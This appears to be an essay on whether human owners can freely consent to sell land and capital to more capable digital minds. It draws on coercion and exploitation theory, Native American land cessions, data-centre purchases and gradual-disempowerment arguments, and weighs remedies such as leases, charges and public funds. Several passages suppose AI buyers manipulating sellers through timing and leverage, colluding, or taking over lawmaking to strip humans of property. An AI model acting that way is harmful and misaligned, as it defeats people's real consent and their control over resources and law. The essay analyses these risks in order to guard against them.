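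Neither an auction nor a price floor would protect an owner from a buyer that could take her land. No bidder would offer more than it would cost to seize the land, and a higher legal minimum price would make seizure more tempting.

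## When does a seller's yes count as consent?

If an owner sells because the buyer could take her land anyway, few people would say she freely agreed, even though she signed a deed. On the usual view, consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, understands what she is agreeing to, and isn't coerced. Delsia Bare, the Kentucky farmer who signed a contract and later withdrew, was plainly competent. But she didn't know who the buyer was, and she feared that the company would have her land seized, so it is doubtful that her consent met the other two conditions.

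### Can you consent to a deal with someone much cleverer?

A seller can be competent to consent even when the buyer is more intelligent. A patient knows far less about surgery than her surgeon, but she can still agree to an operation. If consent required equal intelligence, no human could consent to sell anything to a smarter digital mind, or to take a medicine that one had designed. Competence is a minimum standard, and most adults meet it when they sell a field for $1 million in cash.

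The minimum competence a seller needs to consent depends on the deal. If a digital mind offers shares in a company that will pay the seller according to how much work the mind's copies do over the next 50 years, hardly anyone could judge what the shares are worth. So a very capable buyer can leave a competent seller unable to judge a deal just by writing a complicated contract. A law that required cash or a standard contract for the sale of a home would prevent this, but it would also rule out some clever deals that would have suited both sides.

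If a buyer lies about something important, such as a waste dump next door, the seller's consent is invalid. It is less clear whether a buyer's silence also invalidates consent, because a seller can know what she is giving up without knowing everything the buyer knows.

A digital mind could also get a doubtful yes without lying or hiding anything. Suppose it predicts that a widow would refuse its offer on every day of the year except the anniversary of her husband's death. It calls her on that day and tells her only the truth. Her yes is sincere, but the buyer got it by choosing the one day she would agree.

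### Threats, offers and the seller who has to eat

Robert Nozick gave the standard account of coercion in a 1969 essay. A threat makes refusing worse for you than it would otherwise have been, while an offer makes accepting better. "Sell me the farm or I'll burn your barn" is a threat, and "sell me the farm and I'll pay you $1 million" is an offer.

The difficulty lies in the words "would otherwise have been". In one of Nozick's cases, an owner beats his slave every day, and one morning he promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, since he shouldn't beat the man or own him. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention another case, in which a dealer will stop supplying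 a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The addict prefers the normal course of events, in which the dealer keeps selling, so this is a threat too, even though nobody has a duty to sell drugs.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer, according to *Coercion* (2026), a set of course notes on the debate. Frankfurt's alternative is a "subtraction baseline", roughly how things would stand without the person making the proposal.

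Suppose a drought ruins a woman's crop and she has to sell her farm to buy food. A digital mind that proposes to buy it is making an offer by any of these standards. But if the digital mind had diverted her stream so that she would have to sell, it would be coercing her.

The case that seems most likely falls between these. Digital minds have bought so much land and energy that food has become expensive, though every purchase was lawful. Without this one buyer, food would still be expensive, so the buyer is making an offer. Without any digital minds, the seller would have no need to sell. The normal baseline depends on whether "normal" means last month or the time before digital minds existed, and the moral baseline depends on whether anybody owes her food. People who disagree about these baselines will disagree about whether she was coerced, and a better definition of coercion won't resolve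 their disagreement.

Need alone can't invalidate consent. If it did, nobody could validly consent to life-saving surgery, and the hungry woman couldn't sell her farm to buy food. It would be better to make sure she can eat without selling, because then her consent would mean more.

Comparing an offer with the seller's baseline also fails to identify coercion by a buyer that doesn't need to make threats. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts theories that look at the victim's baseline with theories that look at the coercer, such as how much damage a gunman can do and how likely he is to do it. A digital mind that seized one farm last year could make the neighbours a low, polite offer this year, and they would accept because of its power and record, even though it had not threatened them.

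### A deal can help both sides and still be unfair

The hungry woman's consent may be valid even if the price is terrible. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this kind of deal mutually advantageous exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a lost hiker in a desert who pays a stranger $1,000 for some water. The hiker is better off than if they had never met, but worse off than if the price had been fair.

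It's hard to say what makes a price fair. An equal split of the surplus doesn't work as a test. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by that test she is exploiting the water seller. A starving woman who trades a farm for a month's food also gets more of the surplus than the buyer, since she gains her life and the buyer gains only a farm.

Wertheimer proposed testing whether a deal is exploitative by comparing its price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market where nobody takes special advantage of anyone's ignorance or desperation. Similarly, John Locke thought in 1695 that a merchant could charge more for corn in a town short of food, because that was the going rate there, but couldn't charge a ship in distress 50 times the usual price of an anchor. By Wertheimer's test, a buyer that pays $10,000 for a $1 million farm because its owner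 is hungry has exploited her.

Wertheimer's test is weaker when many sellers are desperate at once. If a million hungry owners have to sell their farms, the market price collapses, and the low price may pass as fair. This fits the philosopher Ruth Sample's complaint, reported in Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, that the test is conservative. Hillel Steiner counts a deal as exploitation only if an earlier injustice made the terms worse for the victim. On his view, a drought victim isn't exploited however little she gets for her farm, which is hard to accept.

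Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone is an exploiter only if he believes, or has reason to believe, that his gains wrong the other person. In everyday trade, people seldom know which side is getting too much. A digital mind that had worked out the seller's lowest price, and why it was so low, could not plead ignorance.

### Should the law forbid such deals?

The case against a ban is that it takes away the victim's best option. According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, if the digital mind has no duty to buy the woman's farm, and the deal helps them both and harms nobody else, then the deal can't be worse than walking away. The forum post *If all trade is voluntary, then what is “exploitation?”* accepts that exploitation is real but warns that laws against it sometimes stop companies from offering jobs that are better than any other available, which leaves everyone worse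 off.

Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. They blame people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster, although those sellers do more good than people who stay at home. One argument against the claim is that a duty can depend on an earlier choice. Nobody has to have children, but anyone who does has to feed them. Similarly, perhaps nobody has to buy from a starving woman, but anyone who does has to pay her a decent price.

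Even if the deal is wrong, a ban may not be the right response. Wertheimer separates how wrong exploitation is from whether anyone should step in. A ban on very low offers, like any minimum price, helps a hungry owner if the buyer would pay more, but leaves her with her plot and no money if the buyer wouldn't.

Courts could treat desperate sales of land the way they can treat rescues at sea. The law professor Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, imagines a crippled ship carrying $1 million in gold and a passing ship that could save it at a cost of $10,000. Any price between those amounts would benefit both sides. Courts that hear such cases can uphold the rescue agreement and cut the price. In a 1903 English case, a tug's master had demanded £1,000 "or no rope", and the judge awarded him £200. In a land sale, the court would instead order the buyer to pay more. Buyers would still make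 offers as long as they expected the court's price to be below the most they would pay. Unlike a ban, this remedy helps a victim who has already agreed to sell.

### Selling to a buyer that makes the law

Europeans and their descendants took over almost all of what is now the United States in about three centuries, and much of the transfer took the form of sales. The law professor Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), argues that the transfer involved both coercion and consent, in a mixture that changed as whites became powerful enough to set the rules for selling land.

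The early sales look the most voluntary. Foner's (2006) review, also called *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, relates Banner's account that Native Americans sold because they wanted manufactured goods and European allies, and because epidemics had killed much of the population and left the survivors with more land than they could use. They also learned to bargain. By the 1760s, a colonial land dealer complained that they were so "cunning and tenacious" that he could hardly buy land without overpaying.

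Oberly (2006), reviewing *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, explains that the law then moved against Native Americans in stages. Until 1763, English law treated them as full owners who could sell their land by ordinary contract. From 1763, only tribes could sell, and only to the British Crown or, later, the United States. After the Supreme Court decided *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823, American law recognised only a right to occupy the land, though the government still expected tribes to give up that right by agreement.

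The government's exclusive right to buy Native American land began partly as a way to protect sellers. In the royal proclamation of 1763, the Crown admitted that "great Frauds and Abuses" had occurred in earlier purchases, according to Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers*. The Independent Institute calls the right a "two-edged sword" because it kept out competing bids as well as crooked land companies.

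Kades shows how this lowered prices. Suppose two settlers each want a tract that they can resell for $3 an acre. If they agree not to compete, they can buy at two cents an acre and make $2.98. If they bid against each other, they pay a dollar and make $2. The agreement probably wouldn't last on its own, because either settler could make more by breaking it and buying both tracts, but a law that allows only one buyer enforces it. The real prices were similar. Tribes typically received about two cents an acre or less for land that the government resold for at least $2.

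Preventing fraud didn't require such low prices. Kades points out that the government could have auctioned the land on the tribes' behalf, checked that each sale was honest, and passed on the winning bid minus its costs.

A tribe could still have refused to sell if refusing had been safe. In 1809, the Miami told William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that they would sell only at the price Americans charged each other. Harrison answered that he would "extinguish the council fire", which they had good reason to take as a threat of war. American negotiators had also threatened the Shawnee with war in 1786. The Secretary of War later admitted that the country couldn't have fought one with any hope of success, but a bluff can coerce as well as a real threat if the victim believes it.

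Officials also looked for someone else who would sign. When several tribes shared land, Harrison made a deal with one, and the others signed for fear of getting nothing. The Kaskaskia had only about 30 people left when they ceded southern Illinois. Officials came to bribe chiefs routinely. After they bribed a Creek faction to sign away land in Georgia, the Creeks executed its leader, but the treaty still helped the government get the land soon afterwards. Those deals raise the question of who has the authority to say yes for a group, which doesn't come up with an individual seller.

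Sometimes buyers helped create the need to sell. Settlers near tribal land killed so much game that the land lost most of its value for the hunters who owned it. In an 1803 letter to Harrison, President Thomas Jefferson wrote that he hoped influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay them off. Buying a debtor's land looks like an offer if we consider only the day of the sale, but it looks more like the diverted stream if we include the years that led up to it.

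Courts also changed how they described what the tribes owned. Singer's *Indian Title* quotes the Supreme Court in 1835 calling the tribes' right of occupancy "as sacred as" white people's full ownership. In 1955, the same court wrote that such a claim "is not a property right". Like the deeds of the 17th century, the treaties of the 19th had signatures and payments, but by then tribes had lost the freedom to choose a buyer and often the power to refuse.

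Foner thinks Banner's account plays down the violence. Many treaties followed military defeats, and Foner calls the signing ceremonies a charade that presented conquest as agreement. In Kades's account, the government mixed purchase and force because it wanted land at the lowest total cost. It bargained when that was cheap, threatened when bargaining failed, and usually avoided war because war was expensive. The early sales Banner describes may well have been real. But the Miami in 1809 couldn't sell to anyone else or safely refuse, so their agreement fails the ordinary test of consent, whatever they were paid.

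### Would digital buyers act like Jefferson?

Guive Assadi, who bases his case for AI property rights on AIs' interest in secure ownership, contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native American tribes with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming so that they could live on much less land and the United States could then acquire the rest. Jackson broke the government's agreements and drove the Cherokee and others from their homes. Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was a mistake even for a selfish country, because tribes further west learned that American promises were worthless, which made later wars more costly.

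But Assadi told Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that Jefferson's alternative would have been a "semi-coerced sale", with ploughs and training as inducements. He thinks it was economically rational but says he isn't claiming it was just. His account is also a little too favourable to Jefferson. Foner notes that Native Americans had been farming for centuries before Jefferson tried to teach them, and Kades reports that Jefferson advised Harrison to bribe chiefs.

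This leaves a serious gap in Assadi's reassurance to human owners. If he is right, sensible digital minds wouldn't behave like Jackson, but they might still behave like Jefferson. They could go through the formalities of a sale and get most of the land at prices their power had pushed down.

Digital buyers would resemble American treaty negotiators in some ways. Harrison negotiated 13 treaties in 12 years, while a leading chief might negotiate two or three in his life. A digital mind could negotiate thousands of purchases a day with people who sell a home only once or twice. American officials also kept better records than the tribes did, and knew more about the tribes than the tribes knew about them.

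The main difference from the tribes' case is that humans start out in control. They write today's property law, run the courts and own the computers, whereas the tribes faced a legal system that somebody else had made. Assadi thinks a shared property system would protect humans for the same reason. Many digital buyers could also compete with each other, while the tribes had only one buyer. And a digital mind doesn't need a particular valley the way settler families thought they did.

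Those advantages could disappear. If digital minds set up a single agency to buy land for all of them, humans would be in the same position as the Miami. If digital minds controlled the legislature, they could redefine what humans own, much as the Supreme Court redefined Native Americans' land rights in 1823. Fair sales in the first decade would then be little evidence that sales in the fifth were fair. Rules against joint buying, and courts that buyers don't control, would do more to keep consent real than any contract wording.

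### Selling for 25 years instead of forever

A mistaken yes does less damage if it wears off. An owner who isn't sure about selling could lease her land instead. Suppose a farm earns a steady $40,000 a year in rent and investors want a 4% return, so that it is worth $1 million. If the tenant pays all the rent in advance, a lease is worth this much today:

| What she sells | Fair price today |
|---|---|
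| 25-year lease | $625,000 |
| 50-year lease | $859,000 |
| 99-year lease | $979,000 |
| The farm, permanently | $1,000,000 |

An owner who leases her farm for 99 years gets almost as much as she would from selling it, and her great-grandchildren get the farm back. If investors expect rents to rise, the lease is worth a smaller share of the sale price, because more of the farm's value comes from rents after the lease ends. Leases should also suit fast digital minds. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, a 25-year lease would feel like 25,000 years, and the mind could move its software elsewhere when the lease ended.

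The Seneca Nation's experience in New York shows the benefit of leasing land instead of selling it. Most of the city of Salamanca stands on Seneca land, under 99-year leases that began in 1892 and cost many householders only a few dollars a year. The leases were bad deals for the Seneca, but they expired in 1991. Because the Seneca still owned the land, they could then charge much higher rents, and the federal and state governments paid them $60 million in compensation. Tribes that had sold their land outright had no chance to get better terms. But the Seneca needed courts and a Congress that would respect the end of the leases, and a human landlord with digital tenants would need the same.

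A lease also partly addresses the worry that a sale binds people who never agreed to it. A farmer who sells doesn't wrong her children, who had no right to inherit that particular farm and may prefer the money. A whole people selling its homeland is different, because no later generation can buy another. But refusing to sell can bind descendants too. When Mervin Raudabaugh sold his development rights to a land trust, he decided for every future owner that the land would stay a farm.

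Cooling-off periods deal with shorter-lived mistakes. American federal rules give people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home. Those rules protect buyers and exclude land, but when a digital mind buys a family home, the rules would need to cover land and protect the seller, who is the one likely to be out-argued. The widow who would say yes on only one day in 100 would almost certainly change her mind within a month. The buyer would have to stay away during that time, or it could keep persuading her. A long wait would also be hard on a seller who needs the money by Friday, because she couldn't use it until the deal was final.

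### Should some things not be for sale?

In a 1982 article, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin distinguished property that is part of someone's identity from property its owner values only for its price. A wedding ring is personal to its wearer but just stock to a jeweller. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), she argued that some things should be "market-inalienable", meaning that people may give them away but not sell them. She worried that pricing everything would change how we see ourselves and each other, and that desperate people would sell things central to their lives.

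On this view, the law might let digital minds buy shares and warehouses but not family homes. Because the rule would depend on the kind of property, it would protect both the starving widow and the contented millionaire.

One objection to a ban is that it overrides the owner. Doyle Watts sold his family's home in Salem Township and retired early, and a ban would have taken that choice from him. Radin called this problem a double bind. If we let poor people sell something precious, we may harm them, but if we forbid the sale and do nothing about their poverty, we take away one of their few ways out of it.

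Native American land provides evidence for both sides. From 1887, the federal government divided many reservations into individual plots, which the new owners could usually sell after 25 years. By 1934, Native landholdings had fallen from 138 million acres to about 48 million. The government itself had sold most of the lost land as "surplus", but individual owners had sold or otherwise lost more than 20 million acres. Congress then restricted sales indefinitely. That kept land in Native hands but made borrowing harder, because banks are reluctant to lend against land they can't seize.

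Owners could instead choose the restriction for themselves. The law could let anyone register her home as not for sale to digital minds and cancel the registration with a year's notice. A farmer who feared being talked into selling could register before any buyer approached her. If she later wanted to sell and retire on the money, she could do so once the notice period ended.

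## What do sales do to people who did not agree to them?

A farmer who registers her home as not for sale can keep it, but her neighbours can still sell theirs to digital minds. If they all do, she may end up beside a data centre, or in a district with too few families to fill a school. Sales that leave her worse off aren't Pareto improvements, even if the buyers and sellers all benefit.

This kind of harm also lowers prices. An owner who expects her neighbours to leave will accept less for her own land, so a buyer can profit from the harm its purchases cause.

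### Three owners who all choose sensibly

Ann, Ben and Cal own adjoining plots. Each plot is worth $100,000 to its owner if neither of the others sells, $70,000 if one does and $40,000 if both do. A digital mind wants all three plots and has no use for fewer. It openly offers Ann $101,000, Ben $71,000 and Cal $41,000.

Ann accepts, because her plot is never worth more than 100 to her. Ben can see that Ann will sell, which makes his plot worth 70 at most, so he accepts 71. Cal's plot is then worth 40, so he accepts 41.

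| | Value if nobody sells | Price received | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 101 | +1 |
| Ben | 100 | 71 | −29 |
| Cal | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Total | 300 | 213 | −87 |

If the three plots are worth 250 to the digital mind, it gains 37 while the owners lose 87, so the sales destroy 50 of value. If the plots are worth 400 to it, the sales create 100 of value, but the owners still lose 87.

Nobody lied or made a threat, and each owner did better by selling than by refusing alone. Requiring the owners' agreement was supposed to prevent purchases that destroy value. The digital mind paid each owner more than the plot was then worth to them, but its other purchases had already lowered that value.

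In *Contracting with Externalities*, the economist Segal (1997) developed a general theory of what happens when one party makes public offers to many others and each person's deal affects the rest. Under conditions that most of his examples meet, there tend to be too many deals if each one hurts the people who refuse, and too few if each one helps them. Holdouts lead to too few deals because an owner who signs early strengthens the position of the remaining owners. The result, which Segal describes as a failure of the Coase theorem, doesn't depend on anyone hiding information.

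The owners could do even worse. Suppose the digital mind offers each of them 41. If each expects the others to sell, all three will sell, and the digital mind will pay only 123. They could defeat this offer by talking to each other, because all three would prefer to refuse together and none would then want to sell alone. But talking wouldn't defeat the offers of 101, 71 and 41, because Ann would gain by breaking a promise to refuse, so they would need a contract that stopped her. This fits Segal's finding that coordination among the people receiving offers reduces the problem without removing it.

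An efficient result can still leave the owners much worse off. Suppose the plots are worth 250 to the digital mind, and it can commit itself to buying the other two plots whenever one owner refuses to pay. It could then charge each owner up to 60 to leave everything as it is. The owners keep their land, which is efficient, but they pay up to 180 in total and gain nothing. In Segal's analysis, the most profitable contract for the party making the offers combines the best total outcome with the worst possible threat in this way.

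### Who pays when a data centre moves in?

Real neighbours' losses are harder to measure than Ben's and Cal's, but some changes around data centres are well documented. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, developers spent at least $125 million on more than 1,500 acres, and a 672-acre data centre is now under construction there, according to Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026). People who stayed have lost many of their neighbours and now live near a building site. In Mason County, Kentucky, Ida Huddleston refused to sell her farm, but the planned data centre would stand next to it. According to Gioino, she told a reporter that she felt sorry for everybody around her.

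Other harms are still mostly fears. Huddleston and her daughter cite reports of water shortages and contaminated groundwater near data centres elsewhere, but nobody can yet know what would happen in Mason County. *Farming for data* (Eriksen, 2026) lists water rights, power and the cost of infrastructure among the questions that data centres raise for the High Plains.

Neighbours could also reasonably fear higher property taxes. If developers pay 17 times the market value for a field, an assessor might decide that the house next door is worth more too, and its owner could get a bigger tax bill. Space Daily reports that such prices have left assessors struggling to understand the market, but that doesn't show that neighbours' tax bills have gone up. Many American states tax farmland according to what it can earn from farming, so rising land prices would probably threaten homeowners more than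 working farmers.

A data centre also pays taxes, which could reduce everyone else's. Mason County officials expect hundreds of permanent jobs and well over a thousand construction jobs. If they are right, some people who never sold anything will be better off.

Farmers who want to buy land may face higher prices when developers are buying too. Farm Policy News quotes Karen Dalton, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, who said frustrated farmers had told her they were having trouble acquiring land. Her account is second-hand and doesn't establish that data centres were the cause. When developers do drive up land prices, the extra money a young farmer pays goes to whoever sells her the land. Economists usually treat this as a transfer rather than waste, unlike water pollution, where nobody gains what the neighbours lose.

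Sales can hurt people who have nothing to sell. If digital minds buy enough land and energy to raise prices, human landowners may gain as much as human tenants lose, but the tenants will still have to pay more for food and heating.

### Losses that fall on other firms

A sale can also hurt people who earned money from the seller. When a farmer sells her farm and moves away, the local vet loses a customer, even if the buyer compensates the farmer in full. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a similar problem with jobs. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces other firms' sales.

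Suppose seven firms compete in the same industry, and one of them replaces a worker with AI. The AI does a task for $30 that the worker would have earned $100 for, so the firm saves $70. The worker makes up 30% of her lost pay from other sources, which leaves her $70 short. She would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that replaced her loses only $5 of this, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

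Each firm therefore automates so much that shareholders lose as well as workers. With these numbers and some further assumptions about how quickly automation gets harder, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would make the most profit if each automated 35%.

A firm could agree to pay its own workers severance, which would reduce the losses by discouraging layoffs and giving laid-off workers money to spend. But most of the remaining loss would fall on rival firms, which are not part of the negotiation. The rivals' employees still have their jobs, so they have nothing to negotiate with the first firm.

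The firms could try to bargain with each other instead. If six of the seven agreed to maximise their joint profits, those six would cut automation to 40%. But each would gain by secretly automating more, and its rivals couldn't easily check. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is the firms' incentives, not transaction costs. This is a little misleading, because Coase counted the cost of checking that everyone keeps to a contract as a transaction cost. A contract that all seven firms signed and a court could enforce would solve the problem.

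The paper's own solution is a tax of $30 on each automated task, equal to the loss to rivals. A tax authority can demand payroll records that a competitor would never see.

In the model, AI is a cheap tool that buys nothing. Digital minds that earned wages could replace some of the lost sales, though they would have little reason to buy from a bakery.

### Can humans sell their influence one farm at a time?

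*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose influence over the world without any AI trying to seize power. Institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, businesses and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

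Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans live well, perhaps better than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that human and AI economies sharing a finite planet could come into conflict over resources, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space.

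The argument is mainly about AI replacing human work and decisions, but it also applies to sales of property. Once human labour is worth little, ownership is one of the few kinds of economic influence people have left. Suppose a woman sells a farm for $2 million more than it is worth to her, and the sale weakens humanity's influence in a way that people would together pay $5 million to avoid. That is less than a tenth of a cent for each of eight billion people. She gains from the sale, but humans as a group lose $3 million. Segal gives vote-buying as another example. A party can buy enough votes to pass a policy that hurts the voters, because each voter knows that her own vote is unlikely to change the result.

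One reply is that the woman still has the money. If a digital mind pays $3 million for a farm with a market value of $1 million, humans are $2 million richer, and she can buy shares, hire lawyers or support a political campaign. The human share of wealth falls only if sellers spend the proceeds or earn less on them than the buyers earn on what they bought.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a broader version of this reply: people who own capital will still have an income when wages disappear, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. The paper considers extreme concentration of power among a few humans much more likely than all humans losing power. But part of this argument assumes that AI systems own little or no capital. Under the sale proposal, digital minds would own a growing amount of it, and they too would have excellent investment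 advice.

The blogger Beren (2024) doubts that human owners can keep up. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares humans to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and outsiders had little chance to buy in because many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners knew how much wheat a field would yield but not how much a factory built on it would earn, so they couldn't set rents that captured the full gain.

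Even small losses add up. If 1% of all capital passes to newcomers each time the economy renews itself, the original owners own about half of it after 69 rounds. If 10% passes each time, this takes about seven rounds, and each round is shorter when the economy grows faster.

But this history is a poor argument against selling. The aristocrats who kept their fields missed out on the new industries, and Beren considers whether they would have done better to sell or mortgage their land and invest the money in those industries. A law against selling land to digital minds could likewise leave humans owning a lot of land that no longer mattered much.

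Reinvesting is harder for small sellers, though. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better managers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts that AI will strengthen this advantage, because when everyone can analyse the same information, only those with enough capital to act on it will profit from it. A farmer with $3 million to invest may therefore earn less than the digital mind that bought her farm.

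Money is also only one source of influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute wealth. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments may stop listening to voters they no longer need. This view may be too pessimistic, since rich countries support many elderly and disabled people who do no paid work. But those countries still depend on citizens who do work, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves.

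A commenter on the LessWrong version of Beren's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, argues that a peaceful decline in the human share is much less troubling if AIs deserve a say over the future, as human children do. Anyone who thinks digital minds' interests matter has to take this argument seriously. It is a good answer to worries about relative disempowerment, but it doesn't address people who can't afford food.

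### Who can sell what nobody owns?

Some resources have no single human seller whose consent would settle the matter. Officials can legally sell public land, for example, but they do so on behalf of people who may disagree. *A Texas city turned farmland meant for public recreation* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the city of Taylor, Texas, sold 87 acres to a data centre developer for $10 million, although a farmer had donated the land decades earlier for public recreation. *Farmer donates land for a park, city sells it* (Tyson, 2026) adds that the project should bring in another $30 million in tax over ten years. The city may well have got a good price, at about $115,000 an acre, but neither the farmer nor the families who wanted a park agreed to the sale.

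No one can sell the atmosphere. A digital mind could pay one country for permission to build gas power stations, but the carbon dioxide would affect every other country too. Similarly, each new satellite in orbit makes collisions a little more likely for the rest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so no government could sell the Moon to a digital mind.

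Contracts about a shared resource can go wrong because a person who refuses to sign still suffers from what the others do. Segal's theory suggests giving someone the right to exclude users from the resource. If one body can keep everyone out and can commit to its offers, this problem disappears and the resource goes to its most valuable uses. Efficiency doesn't depend on which body holds the right, but the choice matters a great deal to everyone else because the holder also gets the money.

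Children and future generations can't sell anything for themselves. Parents and guardians can act for children, and courts can supervise them, but people who don't exist yet have no guardian. If a government sells rights to an asteroid for $1 billion and spends the money, later generations get nothing. If it invests the money at 4% above inflation and spends only that 4%, they get $40 million a year indefinitely. Alaska already has a public fund that pays dividends to its residents.

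### What could limit the damage?

Where officials can measure the harm, a charge is better than a limit, and it leaves every owner free to sell. In the three-owner example, Ann's sale costs Ben and Cal 30 each, and Ben's sale costs Cal another 30. If the digital mind has to pay Ben and Cal for those losses as well as the prices it offered, each owner ends up with 101. The total cost is 303, so the digital mind buys if the plots are worth 400 to it but not if they are worth only 250.

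Nobody knows how to calculate such a charge for lost human influence. Governments could instead limit sales in several ways:

| Limit | Cost in efficiency | Cost to owners' freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total sales | Blocks good sales as well as bad ones | Owners can't sell once others have filled the cap |
| Collective approval | Holdouts and delay | Neighbours can stop a sale |
| Public trust | Trustees may manage badly | None for unowned resources, but large if the trust takes over private ones |
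| Reserved human share | Keeps some resources from those who would pay most | Holders can't sell to digital minds |

A cap is simple, but it could start a rush. If a county let digital minds buy at most 10% of its farmland, owners would hurry to sell before the cap was reached, and buyers could offer them less. The county could instead issue permits to sell that 10% and divide them equally among all owners. An owner who wanted to sell her whole farm would have to buy permits from neighbours who were staying, so those neighbours would get some compensation.

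Collective approval works well for Ann, Ben and Cal if all three must agree, because the digital mind then has to offer each of them at least 100. With a thousand owners, the same rule would bring back the holdout problem. Majority approval avoids that problem but protects owners less. The digital mind could offer 101 to Ann, 101 to Ben and 41 to Cal, for a total of 243, which is still less than 250. Ann and Ben would vote yes, and Cal would then have to sell or live alone. A rule that every owner must get the same price would prevent this, though it would be hard to apply to farms of different quality.

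The group also has to be able to enforce its refusal. Gioino mentions that residents of Saline Township, Michigan, voted down a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and construction began weeks later. An investigation by newsrooms in five states found developers using lawsuits as well as cash offers to get land from reluctant communities, as summarised in Planetizen's *Data center developers are using lawsuits, cash offers to ‘overwhelm’ rural America* (2026).

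A public trust could lease or sell orbits, asteroids and emission permits, and invest the proceeds for present and future people. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a large public fund may be able to make investments that small savers can't, and can vote its shares in the public interest. But citizens control such a fund only through their government, so they could lose the fund if the government stopped listening to them.

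For that reason, some people would prefer universal basic capital, in which each person owns shares directly, perhaps with limits on selling them. Trammell and Ho give an argument for such limits that resembles Segal's. If concentrated ownership gives a few people too much power over everyone else, each person who keeps her shares protects her neighbours as well as herself. The most extreme version they discuss would also give each person a switch that could shut down some of the machines, so that people could still strike after robots had taken their jobs. They admit that switches able to destroy important infrastructure could be immensely risky.

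A reserved share is the most direct protection for human influence, and Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01%, would need something like it to stop them from selling that too. But it can be cruel to individuals. A woman who needs an expensive operation might own $1 million of stock and be unable to sell any of it. Letting her sell to other humans would help, but she would probably get less than a digital mind would pay, and a few rich humans could end up with most of the reserve.

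A reserve of farmland alone could leave humans in the position of Beren's aristocrats, so a broad fund that kept buying into new industries would be safer. Governments could pay for it partly with unowned resources, for example by setting aside the income from a tenth of the asteroids for all humans, including those born later.
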